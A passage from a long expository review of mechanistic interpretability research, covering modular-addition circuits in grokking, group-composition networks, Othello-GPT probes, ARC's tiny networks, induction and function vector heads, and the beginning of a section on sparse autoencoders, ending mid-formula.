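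2. The attention and MLP layers combine the pairs into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. The output weights give every candidate answer c a score:

 cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

4. The network adds up the scores from several frequencies and picks the highest total.

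The same method works modulo 7, where the numbers are small enough to follow by hand. To add 3 and 5 at frequency k = 1, the network places 3 at 154° and 5 at 257°. The angles add up to 411°, which is one full turn plus 51°, and 51° is where the number 1 sits. The score cos(2π(8 − c)/7) is therefore 1 at c = 1. It is also 0.62 at c = 0 and c = 2, which is uncomfortably close. Adding the other two frequencies solves the problem:

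| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| k = 3 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Total | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The waves all peak at the right answer and cancel everywhere else. Modulo 113, a single frequency would always give some wrong answer a score of 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, so the network needs several. Nanda and colleagues found that their network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

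A network could contain a pattern in its weights without using it, so "Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" tested its account with ablations. Replacing the activations of 433 neurons with the values predicted by a formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency raised the loss by only 3%, from a tiny starting value, and did not change accuracy. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. The output weights read from the neurons along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Removing those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

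### What happened before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five key frequencies, they could look for them in earlier versions of the network, using two new measures. Restricted loss is the loss when the output keeps only a constant and the components the algorithm uses at the key frequencies. It is low if the network can already solve the task by rotation. Excluded loss is the loss on the *training* examples after deleting only the key frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread over all frequencies, so this deletion should barely raise the loss of a network that relies on memory.

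They divided training into three phases, counted in epochs (passes through the training data):

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen examples | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | still high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The network built its rotation circuit over thousands of epochs while its performance on unseen examples hardly changed. Memorised answers outweighed the circuit's output, and performance jumped when training removed them. Nanda and colleagues attribute the removal to weight decay, since a network that relies on the circuit alone can work with smaller weights.

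These results count against the random-wandering explanation of grokking. They also changed the question, because most of what people wanted to explain had happened before the moment of grokking they were asking about. More accuracy curves would not have shown this, since seeing it required restricted loss, which nobody could compute without first knowing which frequencies to keep. Still, the two rival explanations were clear enough that people could tell them apart once they had the right measurement, so the problem was mostly ignorance, with some confusion about what the word "sudden" applied to.

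The explanation also has gaps. Both measures can be used only after training, because they depend on frequencies identified in the finished network, and Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when a network will grok. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a constraint that discourages memorising). Yet the run modulo 97 that first made grokking look so strange used no weight decay. Power and colleagues normally trained on random batches and found that noise in training helps, so noise may have played the role of regularisation in that run, but we cannot tell from the three phases of a different network.

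### Two algorithms, or one

"The algorithm for modular addition" is a useful concept if researchers find the same circuit in other networks. Within months, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a different one, described in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They called the rotation method the Clock. It has to multiply quantities that depend on *a* by quantities that depend on *b*, and they argued that attention makes this possible. They therefore trained a transformer with its attention fixed to give both inputs equal weight, whatever their values.

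This network takes the two points on the circle and averages them. The midpoint lies inside the circle, and its direction depends on the sum. The midpoints for each answer fall in a pair of opposite slices, hence the name Pizza. The scores come out as approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the two inputs are, which should not matter for their sum. In the modulo 7 example at k = 1, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for every pair that adds up to 8. The Pizza gives it 1 for 4 + 4, 0.62 for 3 + 5 and only 0.22 for 2 + 6, because 2 and 6 are nearly opposite each other and their midpoint is close to the centre. The other frequencies compensate by contributing 0.90 and 0.62 for 2 + 6.

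Zhong and colleagues looked for this dependence on a − b and found it. When they isolated one circle in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. That circle alone gave the right answer for 33% of inputs, and three circles together gave it for 91%. They then varied attention gradually from fixed to ordinary and saw a sharp switch from Pizza to Clock, which came later in wider networks.

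Zhong and colleagues also found that only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly placed the numbers on clean circles. With two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. The other networks arranged their inputs along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left most of these for later study. The description "fully reverse-engineered" therefore applied to particular networks, and readers of the 2023 papers could not assume that it applied to the next network someone trained.

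In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued that the two circuits carry out the same, more general procedure. They started from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which implies that a number's remainders on division by 7 and by 13 together determine it modulo 91. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the first allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and 10 is the only number below 91 on both lists. McCracken and colleagues expected networks to use such lists whenever the modulus has factors.

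The experiments only partly supported this. The networks often learned one frequency that matched a factor and others that matched none, and the neurons behaved alike at both kinds of frequency. McCracken and colleagues therefore loosened the concept of a coset, a list of numbers that share a remainder. Their *approximate coset* contains numbers that end up close together on the circle at a given frequency. In the modulo 7 table, the scores are positive for 0, 1 and 2 at k = 1, for 1, 4 and 5 at k = 2, and for 1, 3 and 6 at k = 3, so only 1 has a positive score at all three frequencies.

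McCracken and colleagues proved that a network can separate the right answer from the others by a reasonable margin with a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus. They then trained networks of one to four layers on many moduli and found roughly that number. This is a good example of experiments changing a concept, because the team started with a definite hypothesis, found that their data fitted it badly in a particular way, and reached the new definition by examining the misfit.

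Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) and denied that trained networks use the Clock. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' Clock and Pizza networks and looked at the neurons' values before the ReLU. When they took all the neurons of one frequency together, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in both networks, and the points filled the same disc. The Clock network's activations were also strongest when a was close to b, the kind of dependence on a − b that was supposed to identify the Pizza.

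The findings are compatible. Zhong and colleagues found a difference between the two networks in the scores at the end, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found none in what goes into the first layer of neurons. Someone has to decide which stage matters before saying whether the algorithms are the same. McCracken and colleagues compare the situation to two programmers implementing the same search procedure with different data structures, which produces different machine code. That comparison is reasonable, but it makes "same algorithm" depend on the level of description, which measurement cannot determine.

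In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) took a more theoretical approach and asked why training produces these waves. They trained a two-layer network with 512 neurons on addition modulo 23. Every neuron ended up with a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies. A single neuron's signal is noisy, but neurons of the same frequency have evenly spread phases, so their errors cancel in something like a majority vote. They proved, for a simplified version of training, that the frequencies compete within each neuron. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the input and output weights wins. They also divided grokking into one stage of memorisation and two of generalisation, which roughly agrees with the earlier account.

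Even so, McCracken and colleagues list basic facts that nobody can explain. For example, they found that a network with one hidden layer uses every available frequency when it receives the numbers as plain symbols, but only a handful when it first learns its own embedding of them.

### Ranking explanations by proof

Modular addition is one case of a broader task, combining two members of a group. A group is a collection of reversible operations in which doing one after another always gives the same result as a single operation in the collection. The rotations of a clock face form a group, and so do the 120 ways of shuffling five cards, a group called S₅. A network trained on S₅ receives two shuffles and has to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one and then the other.

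In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda generalised the rotation circuit. They argued that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix and multiplies the two matrices. On their account, it then scores each candidate answer by multiplying the product by the candidate's inverse and adding up the diagonal of the result. For clock rotations, this sum is twice the cosine score from modular addition. For shuffles written as five-by-five matrices, it counts the cards that end up where they started, so it reaches its maximum of 5 only when the candidate is right. The networks use irreducible representations, whose matrices can't be broken down into smaller blocks.

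Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network in 2024 and reached a quite different conclusion. In their account, the two inputs' contributions to a neuron cancel if the combined shuffle sends, say, card 2 to position 4. Otherwise, the neuron fires and raises the scores of all the shuffles that send card 2 elsewhere, so the network finds the answer by elimination. The sets of shuffles involved are cosets, and the neurons' weights are nearly constant on them.

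Two competent teams had studied similar networks on the same task and reported different algorithms, each with evidence. Stander and colleagues had run causal interventions, changing parts of the network to test whether its performance responded as their account predicted. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated those interventions on a network where they knew the coset explanation could not hold, and the results went in the same direction. More interventions of this kind would therefore have supported the coset account whether or not it was true of the network being studied.

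Wu and colleagues adopted a stricter test from Jason Gross and others, who proposed in 2024 to turn an explanation of a network into a proof about its accuracy. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee how well it performs without trying every input.

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that works exactly as described.
2. Calculate by how much the idealised network prefers the right answer to the next best one.
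3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the preference exceeds the possible difference. On those inputs, the real network must be right.

The result is a guaranteed minimum accuracy, along with the time it took to compute. A wrong explanation gives a weak guarantee or none, but never a false one, because step 3 lowers the guaranteed accuracy to account for every difference between the explanation and the real weights.

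Wu and colleagues needed a better explanation to obtain such guarantees. They found that the matrices in these networks only rearrange a small set of vectors. For S₅ the most common set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and for shuffles of four cards it is the corners of a tetrahedron. The network uses at least one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors, so a set of five needs 25 neurons. This also explained why networks in the earlier results learned one four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than another of the same size. The rarer one needs a set of ten vectors, and therefore 100 neurons.

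They then tested the explanations on 100 networks trained on S₅:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Coset explanation (Stander and colleagues) | 0% | not reported |
| Explanation by sets of vectors (Wu and colleagues) | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The guarantee averaged 50.4% because it was close to 100% for about half the networks and zero for the rest. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with a guarantee of zero and found that many were built differently, for example with some of the pairs of vectors missing. All 100 networks satisfied both earlier descriptions, so those descriptions could not have revealed the difference. The matrix account gave no useful guarantee because it did not specify how the ReLUs carry out the multiplication.

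The ranking is informative but not final, because turning an informal explanation into a proof requires choices, and Wu and colleagues made those choices for their rivals' account as well as their own. They admit that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary, and that a guarantee of zero is weak evidence against an explanation. They also showed that a neuron fits their account exactly when it has both of the properties the earlier teams had noticed. The matrix and coset accounts each described individual neurons correctly but did not explain how the neurons combine.

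Later authors agree on much of the structure in these networks but have not settled on one vocabulary for it. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two accounts, although Wu's team claimed only a step towards this and said they understood about half of their networks. McCracken and colleagues treat the coset result as a refutation of the matrix account and conjecture that approximate cosets will turn up in every group. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) uses irreducible representations, and links the single frequencies in modular addition to their counterparts in other finite groups. Mathematicians can translate between these descriptions to some extent, and several explanations may fit the same small network, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) emphasises.

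### Black and white, mine and theirs

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and a player who traps a row of the opponent's discs flips them to their own colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next move in a list of moves. The network, Othello-GPT, never received the rules or a picture of the board, but nearly all its predictions were legal moves. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether it kept track of the board or relied on surface patterns in the lists.

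Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the Othello network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations, got about a fifth of the squares wrong, while probes with a nonlinear layer got fewer than 2% wrong. When Li and colleagues edited the activations so that the nonlinear probe read a different board, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the edited board. They concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly. This was hard to reconcile with the widespread view that features are directions, since a linear probe reads a property along a direction.

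In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg relabeled each square as "mine" if it held a disc of the player about to move, "theirs" if it held an opponent's disc, and "empty" otherwise. With these labels, linear probes classified about 99% of the squares correctly in the later layers. Adding or subtracting the corresponding direction in the residual stream was enough to change which moves the network predicted.

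The labels mattered so much because a linear probe cannot compute a disc's color from whether the disc belongs to the player about to move and whose turn it is. Let s be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A disc is black when s and t are equal, so a linear probe for black needs a weighted sum αs + βt + γ that is positive for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and negative for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The two positive sums add up to 2γ, and so do the two negative ones, so γ would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. A nonlinear probe can multiply s by t, so part of its success came from the probe's own computation.

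Labelling the pieces "mine" and "theirs" rather than "black" and "white" makes sense because the network has to predict moves for both players, and the rules are the same for each. The network can then use the same weights on every turn, instead of needing a separate set for each colour.

Li and colleagues asked a precise question, since everyone knew what a linear probe was and which error rate would count as success. The problem was their list of properties to probe for, which came from the way people look at an Othello board and which nobody had thought to question. Larger probes, more games and more layers would all have confirmed the nonlinear result more precisely. Overturning it required a different description of the board, which could be checked with almost the same experiment Li and colleagues had already run. But without their puzzling result, nobody would have had much reason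 to look for another description.

Othello is also a favourable case because researchers know the true state of the board after every move, so they can immediately test whether a new set of labels works. They have no such ground truth when they probe a language model for something like honesty.

### Tiny networks that nobody can explain

These successes all involve tasks with a lot of mathematical structure or a visible game state. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks that shows how quickly the work gets harder. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and many of them do the simple task of reading a list of numbers and reporting the position of the second largest.

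ARC blames the neglect of such networks partly on "lingering philosophical confusion over the meaning of 'explanation' and 'full understanding'". It defines an explanation of a network as an estimate of its loss, or in practice its accuracy, derived from the weights by reasoning rather than by running examples. A practical test is whether the estimate is at least as accurate as one from random examples that takes the same amount of computing. For full understanding, ARC counts, in bits, the surprising coincidences that the explanation has to note or leaves unexplained. The total should be no more than the bits of selection that training put into the network.

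The smallest network in ARC's detailed case study has 10 parameters and compares two numbers. One of the straight boundaries along which its output changes misses the ideal line by a tiny angle. ARC used that angle to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The calculation involves about 40 bits of surprise: 14 for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparing coefficients, and 22 for two near-equalities that training plausibly had to produce. ARC considers this network fully understood and a 32-parameter network more or less understood.

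The next network ARC studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 neurons, and finds the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC could explain what some of the neurons do. One holds roughly the largest number seen up to the step before last, and several others compute the largest number with one position left out. Using this idea, the researchers built a 22-neuron network by hand that reaches 99%. But they could not match most of the trained neurons to their own design, or derive the trained network's 95.3% accuracy.

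Others took up the challenge online. One person fitted a simple formula that captured about 99% of the variation in the inputs to four of the neurons. Another found that removing almost any neuron badly damaged the network's accuracy. An ARC researcher asked whether the second analysis could be turned into an estimate of accuracy by deducing the correlations from the weights, not just observing them. In a talk on 31 August 2026, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Jacob Hilton of ARC still described the models as "uninterpreted".

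With these networks, the order of events differs from the Othello case. ARC first defined what would count as an answer, and the remaining difficulty is simply not knowing how to derive one percentage from 432 known numbers. Others need not accept that deriving a percentage amounts to understanding, and ARC itself says "interpretability" is perhaps not the best word for its approach.

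## Surveys of many language models: induction heads and in-context learning

Researchers can measure the same few things in many language models and look for a pattern, even though they cannot yet analyze a large model neuron by neuron, as they did with the networks that add numbers on a circle. The best-known survey of this kind is about induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

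### How an induction head works

Suppose a model reads "Anna Kowalska rang. Later Anna", with each word as one token. It uses two heads in different layers to predict the next word.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "Kowalska" now also carries the information that "Anna" came just before.
2. At the second "Anna", the induction head looks for a position that carries "Anna" as its previous token. It finds "Kowalska" and raises its score as the next word.

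One head can't do this alone. A head weights each earlier position by comparing that position's contents with the current position's, and before the first step, nothing at "Kowalska" shows which word came before it. Ordinary one-layer transformers therefore have no induction heads.

Researchers at Anthropic first described induction heads in 2021, in a two-layer model without MLP layers. They used the name loosely for several behaviours that tended to occur together. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) needed a definition that a program could apply to find the heads in dozens of models. They gave each model a sequence of random tokens repeated several times, so that it could not rely on familiar phrases. They defined an induction head as any head that, on such a sequence, attends to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching)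 and raises that token's score (copying).

For s random tokens given twice, the prefix-matching score is

[A(s + 1, 2) + A(s + 2, 3) + … + A(2s − 1, s)] / (s − 1),

where A(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head at position i gives to position j. In the sequence "k q m k q m", the head should look at the first q when it reads the second k, and at the first m when it reads the second q. If it gives them 90% and 70% of its attention, it scores 0.8. Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens repeated four times.

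This is a clear case of a loose term becoming sharp because someone had to build a test.

### Thirty-four models

Olsson and colleagues wanted to know whether induction heads explain in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th:

in-context learning = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

They subtracted in the opposite order, which only changes the sign. The loss on a token, measured in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

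The survey covered 34 transformers. The small models had one to six layers, some with attention only and others with MLPs as well. The six larger models had from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers saved 200 versions of each small model during training and 14 or 15 of each large one.

In every surveyed model with more than one layer, in-context learning rose abruptly early in training. In the models used to illustrate this, it was below 0.15 nats before about 2.5 billion tokens and roughly 0.4 after 5 billion, where it stayed. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the ordinary loss curve had a visible bump. Ordinary one-layer models showed none of this. *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) compares the sudden onset of copying with grokking.

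The models' mistakes also fitted the explanation. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model just after the change was better at completing "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter". "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before, so an induction head would have raised its probability.

Two things that appear together may still have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggested one themselves: models might learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads possible along with other mechanisms. They therefore changed the architecture. An attention head compares the current position with a list of numbers at each earlier position, called a key. They let each head mix the key at position j with the one before it:

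new key at j = σ · (key at j) + (1 − σ) · (key at j − 1),

where training sets σ between 0 and 1. This does the previous-token head's work in advance, so a single layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with this change went through the jump, and two-layer models went through it earlier than before. A one-layer model has no layers to combine, so learning to combine them can't be the cause there.

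The strongest evidence came from more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. But the researchers didn't run ablations on the large models, where the compute needed grows faster than model size. Ablations are also harder to interpret when a model has MLP layers, because removing a head may disturb later neurons even if the head had no meaningful role.

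Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Others soon confirmed the mechanism. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention patterns of heads in two-layer models with idealised versions. For the previous-token head, exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the increase in loss that ablating the head would have caused. For the induction head, a simple induction rule recovered about 65%, and also allowing matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, found likely induction heads in the public models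 GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer circuit can blend longer and shorter matches, and that the scale of the attention weights sets the balance between them.

The larger claim spread without the ratings of how strong its evidence was. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that ablating induction heads "wipes out most in-context learning", but doesn't mention that the ablations covered only small models. Barez and colleagues are more careful and report the causal result as a finding about the attention-only model.

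### Heads that carry a task

Most people instead use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, which they measure by accuracy. They give a model a few examples, such as "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", and it continues with "late". An induction head that copies exact tokens can't supply "late", because the word isn't in the prompt.

Olsson and colleagues described both meanings of in-context learning in 2022 and chose falling loss because it didn't depend on which tasks they picked. They expected it to correlate on average with performance on specific tasks. They also found heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that passed the test for induction heads and did more abstract things. One tracked the same sentence across English, French and German. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the same category, such as a month followed by an animal. It was therefore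 reasonable to guess that induction heads, in some looser form, did few-shot learning too.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), by Eric Todd and colleagues, reports a different candidate. They applied their method to the open model GPT-J and other models.

1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate a task correctly, and record each head's average output.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples ("hot: short, tall: cold"), so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
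3. Run the shuffled prompt with one head's output replaced by its average from the first step, and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes.

A small set of attention heads had a large effect across many tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task. Adding the function vector for antonyms to the residual stream can make a model produce antonyms without being shown any examples.

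Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They listed the top 2% of heads by each score. In seven models no head was on both lists, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores were correlated. In most models, heads on one list ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score.

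This correlation had misled people. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they ablated random heads. Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova had found much the same, and *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) still cites their result as corroborating the 2022 claim. Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the ablation but spared any head with a function vector score in the top 2%. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random ones. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy a lot.

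They ran the same ablations on the 2022 measure, which they call token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads now mattered more than function vector heads, although the gap shrank as models grew. So the two kinds of "in-context learning" depend mainly on two largely separate sets of heads.

The comparison is a little unfair to induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose function vector heads by their effect on few-shot answers, but chose induction heads by where they attend in a string of random tokens. Using 26 tasks to select heads and 19 to test them keeps the selection from fitting particular tasks, but the method still favors function vector heads. This bias can't explain why removing induction heads did no more harm than removing random heads.

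In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 in training, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising afterward. Many function vector heads had high induction scores early in training and lost them later, but no heads shifted from function vectors to induction. Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function vector mechanism, and suggested removing induction heads during training to test this.

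### Copying words instead of tokens

The term "induction head" also turned out to be too broad. Models often split a word into several tokens ("waxwing" may become "w", "ax" and "wing"), and a word and its translation rarely have the same number of tokens, so copying one token at a time is a poor way to translate.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads that copy whole words in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They transferred one head's activation, at the position just before the first token of "waxwing", from a prompt in which the word had occurred earlier to one in which it had not. They then measured the probability of the word's *second* token, "ax". A head that raises this probability is probably carrying the whole word. They call these concept induction heads and found that such heads attend to the last token of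 a word, whereas token induction heads attend to the next token to copy. There was little overlap between the top concept induction heads and the top token induction heads.

In Llama-2-7b, ablating the token heads destroyed the model's ability to copy nonsense but left translation mostly intact. Ablating the concept heads damaged its ability to translate and to produce synonyms and antonyms, but not its ability to copy. Either kind of head was enough to copy ordinary English words. The results were similar in two other models and less clear in Pythia. With 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

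Function vector heads do a third job, which in translation is to set the output language. When Feucht and colleagues moved the outputs of concept heads from a Spanish–Italian translation prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one, the model gave the Spanish prompt's word in Chinese. When they moved the outputs of function vector heads between translation prompts, the output language changed but the word stayed the same. The two kinds of head overlap. In both Llama models, the strongest concept head is also the strongest function vector head.

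The 2022 guess that models contain a fuzzier kind of induction was therefore right, but heads other than the standard induction heads do much of the fuzzy copying. Counting heads with high prefix-matching scores would have missed them, because that score measures attention to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.

### Training models not to copy

In all the ablations so far, researchers removed heads from a saved model and tested it without further training. Such tests can't show whether a model needs induction heads to develop few-shot learning during training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by changing what the model learns from.

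Hapax is a training method that leaves out of the loss every token a model could predict by copying. In "Anna Kowalska rang. Later Anna Kowalska", the second "Kowalska" does not count because the same pair of tokens has already occurred. The method is named after the term for a word that occurs only once in a text. Researchers trained two billion-parameter models on the same text and used Hapax for one of them, which removed 31.7% of the tokens from its loss.

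They had first tried to penalise the attention pattern directly. The prefix-matching score fell, but the model kept copying by reading the information from a neighbouring position. The definition that made the 2022 survey possible identifies copying by where a head attends, and under this penalty the attention pattern no longer tracked copying.

| | Ordinary training | Copying suppressed |
|---|---|---|
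| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads that reach a prefix-matching score above 0.8 | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Few-shot accuracy, 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, with the right answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Few-shot accuracy on past tenses, plurals, synonyms and antonyms | 30.3% | 39.8% |

The 34 tasks require the model to produce answers itself, such as "Cairo" after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt". When Şahin and colleagues left out the same number of tokens at random, the resulting control model still repeated random tokens with 93.5% accuracy at step 5,000. The loss of copying therefore came from which tokens they left out.

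The altered model's higher score in the fourth row needs careful interpretation, because the examples in those prompts never have the right answer. If a task has two labels and the right one is "positive", every example must be "negative", so a model that copies will answer wrongly. The ordinary model's score on judging sentiment fell from 64.6% to 2.7% under this rule. The last row is better evidence, because answers to those tasks seldom recur in the examples, and keeping them out hardly changed either model's score. But the altered model did much worse than the ordinary one at classifying whole passages with the usual prompts (9.4% against 39.2%), and on most tasks where the answer is in the prompt.

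Accuracy was low for both models on many tasks. The main comparison used one run of each, though a larger pair of 2.8 billion parameters and two further seeds showed similar trends. The experiment shows that few-shot learning can develop without the sudden jump, but not that it can develop with no induction at all, because some prefix matching remained. Function vector heads still formed, which weakens the stepping-stone conjecture.

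Şahin and colleagues also re-examined the 2022 measure, token-loss difference. It jumped in the ordinary model and got worse during training in the altered one, even though the altered model was learning few-shot tasks. They then recalculated it using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The jump in the ordinary model disappeared and the two models no longer differed significantly, so the well-known jump had mostly reflected the model learning to copy.

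Other training experiments support the view that induction heads form in response to a demand for copying. Şahin and colleagues describe work by George Wang and Daniel Murfet, who could speed up, delay or prevent induction in a 3-million-parameter model by changing how much particular tokens counted in training. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gave models a separate component that copies. In a test with 128 tokens, these models had 4 induction heads and copied better than ordinary models, which had 13 to 15.

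Induction heads may also matter more for few-shot tasks in some model designs than in others. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) examined models that gain layers during training and models that run the same layers repeatedly. Ablating many induction heads, while sparing the top function vector heads, reduced few-shot performance more in these models than in an ordinary one.

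### Whether a larger survey would have helped

The 2022 survey measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens. After the jump, the difference was about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, though few people would expect the two to be equally good at learning a task from examples. Olsson and colleagues listed this among their unexplained curiosities and found much the same result at other token positions. They also found that large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which a measure starting at token 50 can't detect.

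A thirty-fifth model would presumably also have scored about 0.4. Testing more models would have made the jump look more universal and given people more confidence in a number they were misinterpreting. The confusion came to light when Yin and Steinhardt measured both kinds of in-context learning in the same models, with the same heads removed. Olsson and colleagues had defined both kinds three years earlier, in 2022, but that had not cleared up the confusion, because only an experiment could show that the two measures gave different results.

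The range of models did matter once both measures were in use. In the smallest model Yin and Steinhardt tested, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head affected few-shot accuracy about equally, so a study confined to small models would have missed the difference between them in larger ones.

Surveys also turn up oddities for other researchers to explain. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues noticed a few heads that match prefixes as induction heads do but lower the score of the token they find. *Copy Suppression* (2023) followed up with a close study of a single head in GPT-2 Small, and found that heads that suppress copying on one language task tend to do so on random tokens too.

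Yin and Steinhardt recommended keeping "in-context learning" for few-shot learning and calling the other measure token-loss difference. Şahin and colleagues adopted the new name, but not everyone has. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ablated the top induction head in each of eight small models and found a significant effect on "in-context learning" in three of them. It used a test of completing copied sequences, the task researchers use to identify induction heads, rather than either of the two measures from 2022.

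## A programme run at scale: sparse autoencoders

Researchers have run a great many experiments with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) without settling what a feature is. From 2023 on, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and many academic groups trained SAEs on many language models, and the dictionaries grew from hundreds of entries to tens of millions. Many researchers hoped to list every feature in a model. Paulo and Belrose point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) that this hope presupposes that a network divides into features in one objective way, and that SAEs can find the division.

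### What the loss counts as a feature

An SAE turns an activation h, a list of d numbers, into a much longer list z of F numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds h from z. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the two steps as:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ is often a ReLU. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the F columns together are the dictionary. If the entry for "France" has the value 2 in z, the SAE adds twice that entry's direction to the rebuilt activation ĥ. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

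L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α · R(z).

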